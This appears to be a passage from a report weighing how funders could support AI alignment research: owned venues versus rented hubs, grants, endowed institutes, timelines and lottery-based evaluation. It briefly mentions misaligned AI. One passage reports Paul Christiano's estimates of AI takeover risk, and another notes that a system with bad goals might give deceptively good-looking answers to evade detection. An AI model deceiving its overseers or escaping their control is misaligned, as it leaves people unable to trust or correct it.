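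| Resale value | $9 million | $4 million |
| Loss on the building | $1 million | $6 million |
| Saving per year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Years until owning is cheaper | 2 | 12 |

The building and the rent are the same in both columns, so a funder unsure of the resale value can't tell whether two years of use or twelve would justify the purchase. An ordinary office block in a big city has many possible buyers, but a listed manor house has few, and restoring it for alignment workshops doesn't add any.

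The saving from owning depends on how much the institute uses the rooms. If it needs them only half as often as expected, a renter's bill falls to about $800,000, while an owner still pays nearly all of the $1.1 million. Owning then costs more than renting every year, whatever the building later sells for. Wytham's planners raised this concern when they said they lacked good data on usage.

The plan in *Lighthaven DC* depends heavily on demand that does not exist yet. The recommended building would be about 12,000 square feet, perhaps a former church, financed by a $12 million loan and $6 million in grants. Payments on the loan, at 8 per cent interest, and running costs would each come to about $1 million a year. *Lighthaven DC* estimates that AI policy groups and their friends in Washington already spend more than $50,000 a month, or about $600,000 a year, on shared offices and event space.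 If all of that spending moved to the new building, it would cover less than a third of the $2 million annual cost.

So the building could not pay for itself by replacing rent. It would need events that nobody holds now, including a corporate booking every week and a large conference every month. Those events may be a good reason to build it, since the aim is to bring politicians' staff into contact with people who study AI, but a funder would have to judge whether they are worth the money.

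### What it is worth to wait

The rule treats T as known, but a funder of a young field can't be sure how long it will need a building. FTX collapsed seven months after Effective Ventures bought Wytham, and the events planned for the building became much harder to fund. A funder who rents for a year can find out about such changes before committing to a purchase. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open "option value".

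Suppose the same building would resell for $7 million, a loss of $3 million, and the institute has a 60 per cent chance of needing it for ten years and a 40 per cent chance of needing it for only one. Over ten years, buying saves $5 million in rent, which leaves the owner $2 million ahead after the resale loss. Over one year, it saves only $500,000, which leaves the owner $2.5 million behind. On average, buying now beats renting by $200,000 (0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $2.5 million).

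Suppose the funder instead rents for the first year and buys only if the institute still needs the building. If it does, the institute uses the building for nine years and saves $4.5 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. If it doesn't, the institute moves out and loses nothing. The average gain is $900,000, which is $700,000 more than the average gain from buying now.

Keeping the choice open is therefore worth up to $700,000 in extra rent to the funder that year. At the Lightcone Offices, being able to leave quickly cost perhaps an extra $280,000 a year.

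Waiting is less useful if the right building may be gone later or if the funder would learn little in a year. Lightcone found the Rose Garden Inn by looking through satellite pictures of the area, and the hotel wasn't for sale when Lightcone approached its owners. If a hotel like it comes up only once a decade, a funder who postpones may end up without one. But few institutes need anything so unusual at the start. Even *Lighthaven DC*, which calls for a permanent home, allows for a long lease if the staff can alter the rooms.

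The managers of a rented hall also can't knock down a wall to make a corner where people will stop and talk, and Lightcone's team thinks such details are much of the reason people like Lighthaven. A funder who agrees should apply the rule as if owning saved more rent each year.

### Commitments that no one can resell

A permanent post can cost as much as a building. An institute that hires a researcher at 40 and spends $300,000 a year on salary, pension and support until they retire at 70 will spend $9 million, and the post has no resale value. A funder who regrets the choice of subject can sell the offices within a year or two, at some price, but will still be paying salaries decades later. The researcher may, however, produce something worth far more than $9 million.

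Dependence on one funder ties the institute to that person's wishes and finances. Tallinn lent Lightcone $20 million, which makes him in effect its landlord, and he is also its main institutional donor. He provides much of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away. When FTX's bankruptcy estate claimed back money that Lightcone had received, he contributed $1.7 million towards the settlement as an advance on future gifts. Until $1.29 million of that is paid off, he expects to give Lightcone only half of what the fund's advisers recommend.

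The funder can be locked in too. Lightcone put off its 2024 interest payment for a year and paid it in 2025. A lender with $20 million in a building that might sell for $15 million has good reason to be patient, and may find it hard to say no the next time the borrower is short of money.

Open Philanthropy most regretted the reputational harm from the Wytham grant. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, wrote that it was not a big problem in itself that the grant fell below the foundation's new standard, since a funder that never makes such grants is too cautious. He thought his mistake was considering only the risk to Open Philanthropy. He had not foreseen that critics would make an "effective altruist castle" a symbol of hypocrisy, and that this would hurt many people who had no part in the decision.

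Defenders of Wytham replied that organisations rent venues that cost more per day and nobody complains. They have a point about the cost, but it doesn't help a funder much, because a picture of a manor house draws more attention in a newspaper than a hotel bill does. Lightcone has had less trouble of this kind. It announced Lighthaven publicly in September 2023 with pictures and prices, and a commenter under Lightcone Infrastructure's post thought Wytham would have been received much better if its owners had been as open from the start.

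A host can also lock an institute in, even if the institute owns no property. The Future of Humanity Institute had money it could not spend because the Oxford faculty that housed it would not let it hire. Funding for IPAM, the mathematics institute at UCLA, stopped in 2025 because of a dispute between the university and the institute's funder.

Most of IPAM's money comes from the US National Science Foundation. At the end of July 2025, the foundation suspended hundreds of grants to UCLA, including IPAM's, as part of the Trump administration's dispute with the university over alleged antisemitism. Nobody had accused IPAM's mathematicians of anything. About two weeks later a federal judge ordered the foundation to restore the grants, and the foundation later renewed its support for IPAM.

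Even a stop this short can do damage. IPAM's organisers invite visitors up to a year ahead, and the visitors then arrange leave from teaching. If they stop trusting that a programme will happen, some will make other plans long after the money returns. But IPAM's visitors kept their university salaries throughout. An institute with forty people on its own payroll would have had to find their next month's wages, so permanent posts need a larger reserve than visiting programmes do.

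An endowment would have protected IPAM from this, but few institutes get one that covers their costs. The Santa Fe Institute never raised the $250 million its founders wanted. Two cheaper protections are a second funder and an agreement that lets the institute keep its grants if it leaves its host.

### Institutes designed to change or end

Some research organisations commit to researchers for decades but can change subject when those researchers retire. Germany's Max Planck Society runs more than eighty institutes and builds most of them around directors, each with a department, a budget and great freedom. When a director retires, the department normally closes. The society then decides whether to appoint someone in the same subject, move to a new subject or close the whole institute.

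An early case is the Max Planck institute in Starnberg, near Munich, whose interests were close to those of the alignment field. It studied how science and technology were changing the conditions of life, including the danger of nuclear war. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker directed it from 1970, and the Max Planck Society closed his department when he retired in 1980. His co-director, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, resigned the next year, and the institute did not survive in its old form. Admirers regretted losing a place for questions that belonged to no single discipline, but the society had shown that it could end an institute without dismissing its director.

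Waiting for a director to retire is a slow way to change course, though. A director appointed at 40 may run a department for more than 25 years, and by most forecasts AI systems will surpass people much sooner than that. An alignment institute might have to change its subject several times during one director's tenure.

Fixed-term research areas are faster. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays investigators at their own universities and also has a campus with laboratories and housing at Janelia, in Virginia. Janelia's group leaders don't get tenure, and it now plans its research in areas meant to last about 15 years. When an area ends, the campus and its workshops remain, and people working on another subject can move in. This suits buildings that can serve many subjects, such as laboratories, but perhaps not a house designed for one community's retreats.

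A sunset clause sets an end date in advance. Germany's main research funder pays for collaborative research centres at universities for at most twelve years, with a review before each new four-year stage. The Olin Foundation, which paid for law and economics programmes in American universities, applied the idea to itself. Its founder wanted it to spend all its money within a generation so that later trustees could not drift from his aims, and it closed in 2005. The programmes had to find other support, and those inside established law schools were well placed to do so.

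When an institute has an end date, researchers start looking for other jobs two or three years before it, and the best find them first. People also avoid starting long projects. A funder can reduce these problems by deciding on renewal well before the end date, or by promising each person a fixed period of pay after closure, much as the Hughes institute does for investigators who fail a review. The funder can calculate the cost of that pay in advance.

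Wytham's agreement set a condition for selling the house but no date. Effective Ventures and its funder had to decide, under public criticism, whether the venue had failed, and the project then had only weeks of funding left. A clause requiring a review after, say, three full years of operation would have given the house a fairer trial and let its managers take bookings up to a known date, though it would not have raised the house's resale value.

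*Lighthaven DC* recommends protecting the venue rather than the funder, by having a founder raise two and a half years of running and loan costs before buying anything. A new venue will probably look like a failure after about 15 months, when renovations are late and paying customers are scarce. A director who has to raise money then may lose the building and everything spent on it, which Lightcone came close to doing twice. But a $5 million reserve would also let a venue that really is failing carry on for longer, and the study leaves it to the board to judge whether the venue is failing. A funder who wanted to keep some control could hold back part of the reserve, and agree at the start on a release date and the number of bookings required.

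## How could a funder choose between a grant, a residency, a lease and a campus?

A funder who wants to help alignment researchers has at least six options: project grants, person grants, a thematic programme inside an existing institute, a rented hub, an owned venue, or an endowed institute with permanent posts.

### Prices, speed and exits

The table below assumes that a researcher's salary and accounts cost $200,000 a year, or about $16,700 a month. It leaves out computing, which costs about the same wherever people work.

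In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, budgets $11.62 million a year for an institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, and 20 to 30 visitors who each stay three to six months. That is about 280 researcher-months a year, at roughly $41,000 each. He puts the lease, for about 25 people outside a big city, at $800,000 a year, or about $2,700 per person per month. With lunch and staff, a desk at a hub might cost $4,000 a month.

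Lighthaven costs about $300,000 a month to run, or $3,750 per resident with 80 residents and $15,000 with 20. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* describes a four-week course that offers visitors $5,000 towards travel and housing.

| What the funder buys | When it fits | Cost per researcher-month | Time to start | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Someone has a defined piece of work to do | $17,000 | One to four months | Ends after one to three years |
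| Person grant | Someone needs years to try an unusual idea | $17,000 | Three to six months | Ends after three to five years or more |
| Thematic programme in an existing institute | Two groups need to learn each other's subject | $5,000 if employers keep paying salaries, otherwise $22,000 | Six months to a year | Ends when the visitors leave |
| Rented hub | Researchers lack an office and colleagues | $21,000 | Weeks to months | Notice of two months or more |
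| Owned venue | Many events need rooms that nobody rents out | $20,000 if full, $32,000 if a quarter full | About a year | Sale, perhaps at a loss |
| Endowed institute with permanent posts | A question needs decades and independence from its funders | $41,000 | A year to open, four or five to fill | Hardly, until people retire |

The institute's price isn't quite comparable with the others, because Wallsten's budget includes editors and large meetings with officials. Without them, the price would still be about $36,000.

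Grants can be fast, but many aren't. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) offers a year's salary and $150,000 to people who want to start an organisation, and promises a decision within six weeks of the first conversation. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, takes about three months after its deadline to decide, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Its grants, typically $30,000 to $100,000, come with computing and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin. It strongly prefers people who will use the desk, and gives money alone only in exceptional cases. That makes sense if the grant's value lies in the desk, but it excludes most people whose family or job keeps them in another city.

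Person grants are the hardest of the six to find. Schmidt Sciences gives them through its AI2050 programme. The 2026 group has six senior and 22 early-career researchers, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI scientists. The programme covers everything needed for AI to benefit society, so only part of its funding goes to alignment.

### What people proposed in 2026

Wallsten's plan for an AI governance institute is the most fully costed proposal for a new institute. He thinks people in that field lack the concepts to argue usefully. His model is the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation whose staff spent about fifteen years after 1948 working out ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, which diplomats later relied on to negotiate arms control. He wants scholars with no programme directors above them, in a town far from any capital, under a board that answers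 to no university. He cites the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as a reason.

He also wants companies that build AI to pay for it with a $250 million endowment that they could never take back, with no board seats for donors. At 5 per cent, the endowment would yield $12.5 million a year.

Wallsten acknowledges several objections to his proposed institute: existing centres might do the work if they had more money, several small institutes might do better than one, and AI may be too diffuse a problem for any theory like deterrence. He also concedes that nobody will ever know whether the ideas about nuclear strategy would have emerged without RAND. He answers that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking the right concepts in ten years' time could cost far more. That is a good argument for funding the research, but not for funding it through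 an institute, because the same money in grants would support 58 people, while his institute would have 14 residents and an average of nine visitors at a time.

The plan has two practical problems. The offices would hold about 25 people, but the institute would have 26 permanent staff, plus visitors. And Wallsten says that the founders should redesign or abandon the institute if it has not informed a single decision by a government or company after five years. Donors who had irrevocably given $250 million could not enforce that. Only the board could, and its members would have to redesign or close their own institute. An irrevocable endowment protects researchers from donors who dislike their findings, but it also prevents donors from withdrawing the money if the researchers fail.

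An alignment institute on the same plan would cost more because of computing. Wallsten budgets $300,000 a year for everyone's computing and data. Constellation's Astra fellows can each spend up to $15,000 a month on computing. At that rate, computing for Wallsten's 280 researcher-months would cost $4.2 million, bringing the total to about $15.5 million a year.

People have also proposed residences in Asia, though none with a budget like Wallsten's. One is a residential programme inside a leading Chinese university, modelled on Schwarzman Scholars, which brings graduates from many countries to Tsinghua University in Beijing for a year. Students would live, train and cook together, and the organisers would help them find jobs in AI safety before they left. The argument for it is that China has some of the best AI companies but nothing like Berkeley's shared offices, and that an agreement between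 China and the United States to check each other's use of computing power would need experts on both sides. A university could also provide visas, which matters for students from poorer countries. But the programme has no host yet, and its proposer doesn't know whether it is feasible.

A funder could test a residential program cheaply by paying for one summer at a university that already has dormitories. Permanent residences need not be expensive either. The founder of the "EA Hotel" in Blackpool, a faded English seaside resort, bought the building for less than the price of an average British house, and it has housed people working on effective altruist causes since 2018.

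Established institutes have so far mostly hosted single lectures or one-day events on alignment. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, lectured in 2026 at IPAM, the mathematics institute in Los Angeles. In December 2025, the University of Sydney's mathematical research institute hosted Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning when even the probabilities are uncertain. This mathematics may apply to AI systems in a world too complicated for them to model fully. The Simons Institute in Berkeley, which runs semester-long programmes on the theory of computing, helped organise a workshop on AI governance, according to Funcheap's events listing *AI Governance Workshop*.

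A full semester on alignment at one of these institutes would need a few organisers, up to a year's notice, and pay for visitors who have no university salary. Most mathematics institutes do not budget for that pay, so an alignment funder could offer to cover it. The timing is good because the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million in October to help mathematicians cope with AI. A few days later, in *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), it invited applications from institutes that combine mathematics and AI.

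In autumn 2026 Iliad ran a three-month fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment without a host institute, using space at LISA, the London hub. It ran four-week courses alongside the fellowship, and fellows could drop in on them. LISA already had desks, so Iliad only had to find participants and teachers.

### How long does the funder have?

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year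 at about 10%*. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is well informed. He also said that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training methods until their security is better.

A funder can use such odds to estimate how much to discount slow projects. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance each year that superintelligence arrives and human alignment research stops making a difference. The chance that the research can still make a difference after four years is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. Wallsten's institute would reach full strength in its fourth or fifth year, so on these odds it would probably be too late. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the chance after four years is 81 per cent, and the delay matters little.

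| Yearly chance that the period ends | Still open after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 90% | 81% |

The discount leaves out where a funder's money will make a difference, which may be mostly in the slower futures. If superintelligence arrives next year, a new grant can hardly help either, since a researcher who applies today may not start work until spring. If governments or companies do slow down, as Christiano wants, an institute may have ten more years in which it could train people. It would be odd for a funder to support a pause but plan as if one could not happen.

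Short horizons are a reason to bring people together now, as Resolution's founders argued, in space that somebody else owns, but they don't justify buying a building or promising anyone a post until retirement.

Christiano seems to plan on a short horizon. *Returning to ARC* sets out his plans for the next six months, in a small organisation that expects to grow fast. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. That favours funding several approaches at once over letting one institute's founders choose which to pursue.

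### If AI does the research, do people still need to meet?

AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised, and it did none of the work entirely alone. Anthropic's researchers drew up a list of tasks from internal records, and Claude itself judged how much of each one AI was doing. The percentage is therefore approximate, but the rise is too large to be an artefact of the method.

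In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish a research task without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25 per cent). Outside evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the nonprofit METR and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities were also improving and getting harder to measure.

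One conclusion is that researchers will need each other less. Someone who used to ask a colleague down the corridor how to fix an experiment can ask a model, at any hour and in any city. A person with twenty agents may get as much done as a small team did, without needing a team's office. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If agents become good enough to do alignment research, as OpenAI hopes, a campus that opens in 2029 would house people who mostly read reports, and the funder's money should go on computing instead.

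One could reach the opposite conclusion by looking at the work left for people. In a September report with the same title, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These tasks seemed to suffer in Lin, Frey and Wu's study of scattered teams, and agents are taking over the more technical work first. An agent that fails more than half the time also needs someone who can tell when it has failed. This is especially hard in alignment, because a system with bad goals might deliberately give answers that only look good. Beginners probably learn to spot such answers by watching someone experienced do it.

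Each conclusion may hold for different people. An established researcher who knows what to ask can manage with agents and an occasional week with colleagues. A newcomer who can get any experiment run but doesn't know which ones are worth running may need a mentor nearby more than before.

Automation also makes a shared room cheaper relative to the other costs of research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users up to $23,000 (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Over 21 working days, the median is about $50,000 a month. If a researcher costs $16,700 a month, a desk at $4,000 a month must make them 24 per cent more productive to be worth buying. If the researcher also uses $50,000 of AI a month, a 6 per cent gain is enough. Few alignment researchers outside the companies have anything like that budget, but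 rent will matter less as their spending on AI rises.

### Does new AI wealth remove the limit on money?

The money available for AI safety is growing quickly. GovAI tells would-be founders that more funding is available for ambitious projects than ever before, and that there are too few organisations to do all the work. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large share of the company, promised $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Wallsten thinks that a few AI companies could endow his institute without noticing the cost.

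If money is no longer scarce, the cost of a researcher-month matters less than the things money can't quickly buy. Experienced mentors are probably scarcer than applicants, since MATS's mentors had room for only about a fifth of the people who reached the last stage for summer 2026. An institute that let mentors teach more people in the same time would then be worth a high price, but one that hired mentors away from their fellows would do harm whatever it cost.

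But a funder should be careful about counting on money that hasn't arrived, as the buyers of Wytham Abbey counted on FTX's. Much of the new wealth is stock in a few companies whose share prices could all fall together. It also comes from people with a stake in the results.

Large donors will probably pay for popular research in the usual cities anyway, so a small independent funder with $10 million can add more by supporting people those donors would overlook or find awkward.

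### Ten million dollars over three years

Suppose the funder has that sum, must spend it within about four years, and wants new ideas in alignment from people outside the AI companies. Suppose also that each researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary and accounts, $60,000 in computing (low because the group includes many theorists), and $30,000 for a room and travel, for a total of $290,000.

Three of the six options are easy to rule out. A $10 million endowment would yield $500,000 a year, enough to pay two of Wallsten's senior scholars, with nothing left for a building. His institute would need $15–23 million for its first three years, before reaching full size. Buying and renovating a building for $10 million would leave no money for people to work in it. The funder could lease a hub, but for about ten people it would be simpler to rent desks at Constellation or LISA, and those who prefer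 to stay at home could spend the $30,000 there.

That leaves grants and thematic programmes. If everything went on grants, the funder could support 34 researcher-years, or 11 people for three years. A mixture might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eight person grants for three years | $6.24 million |
| Room and travel money for those eight | $0.72 million |
| A three-month programme for 20 visitors, at $15,000 each a month | $0.90 million |
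| A second programme, if the first goes well | $0.90 million |
| Evaluation | $0.30 million |
| Reserve, enough to extend three grants by a year | $0.94 million |
| Total | $10.00 million |

The $15,000 a month is based on the assumption that some visitors' employers will keep paying them and other visitors will need a full stipend. The evidence from Paris suggests that the programmes should mix people who wouldn't otherwise meet, such as alignment theorists with economists or statisticians. The reserve is there because the Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, and a researcher with a three-year grant may spend the last year looking for a job.

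Once the reserve is spent, this plan pays for 27 researcher-years of grants, about seven fewer than if the whole budget went to grants. In return, the funder gets 40 visitors and a test of whether bringing them together works. The programmes are worth their cost if they lead four of the 40 to each spend two years on alignment instead of something else, and if those four are about as good as the people the grants would have paid.

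The choice depends heavily on the funder's time horizon. A funder who accepts Christiano's odds should drop the second programme and the reserve, make the grants last 18 months, and support about twice as many people at once, with more computing for each. A funder who expects twenty years of work could support five people for nearly five years each with the same money. A funder who can't decide could start with the plan above and reconsider after 15 months, having spent only the money for the first programme and less than half of the grant money.

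Grants alone would be the best use of the money if the funder already knew eleven excellent people who lacked only a salary. If good people had salaries but had never met, it would be better to spend most of the money on programmes. The funder could spend a few weeks asking researchers which case is closer to the truth, at almost no cost.

### Building in a test

The funder could admit some people at random to learn whether its programmes work. For each programme of 20, a panel would rank the applicants and give places to the best ten. It would then draw lots for the other ten places among the next 20, all of whom it would be happy to have. Winners and losers of the draw would differ only by luck, so if the winners do better afterwards, the programme is probably the reason. Several research funders, including the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, already use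 lotteries to choose among applications of similar quality.

The draw is unlikely to lower quality much if the panel can't reliably tell the fifteenth applicant from the twenty-fifth. Mentors who have to work closely with each person may reasonably object to having one chosen at random. They could instead list everyone they would gladly take, and the draw could be made from that list.

Two programmes would give only 20 winners and 20 losers, which is too few. Suppose 80 per cent of the winners and 65 per cent of the losers end up working on alignment. With groups that small, luck alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. If MATS filled half of each programme's 120 places outright and drew lots for the rest among the next 120 candidates, its three programmes a year would give 180 winners and 180 losers. Luck would then produce the same gap less than one time in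 500. A small funder might learn more by paying MATS to run that lottery than by running its own, though the results would cover newcomers in short fellowships and might not apply to visiting economists.

This lottery would measure the effect of the whole programme, including the stipend and the mentor. Measuring the effect of the workspace alone would need a different lottery. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, lets fellows work either at Constellation or remotely, according to AI Safety Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*. If OpenAI randomly assigned the fellows who would accept either option, the two groups would have the same funding, mentors and dates, and would differ only in where they worked.

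The funder should decide what to measure before the first draw. It could record where everyone works one year and three years later, and who their new co-authors are. It could also ask outside researchers to rate each person's best piece of work without knowing who had won a place. In the plan above, the first programme would run in months seven to nine. By month 15 the funder could see whether visitors were still working with people they had met there, and decide on the second programme. That is too early to see good research, so the funder could only rule out a programme that had led to no lasting collaborations. People with no stake in the next contract should do the judging, as Wallsten recommends for his institute.

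Some losing applicants will join another fellowship, which will make the programme look less useful than it would be in a field with fewer fellowships. Others will stop answering emails, and these may be the ones who left the field. Part of the $300,000 should therefore pay losing applicants for their time, at the same rate as winners.
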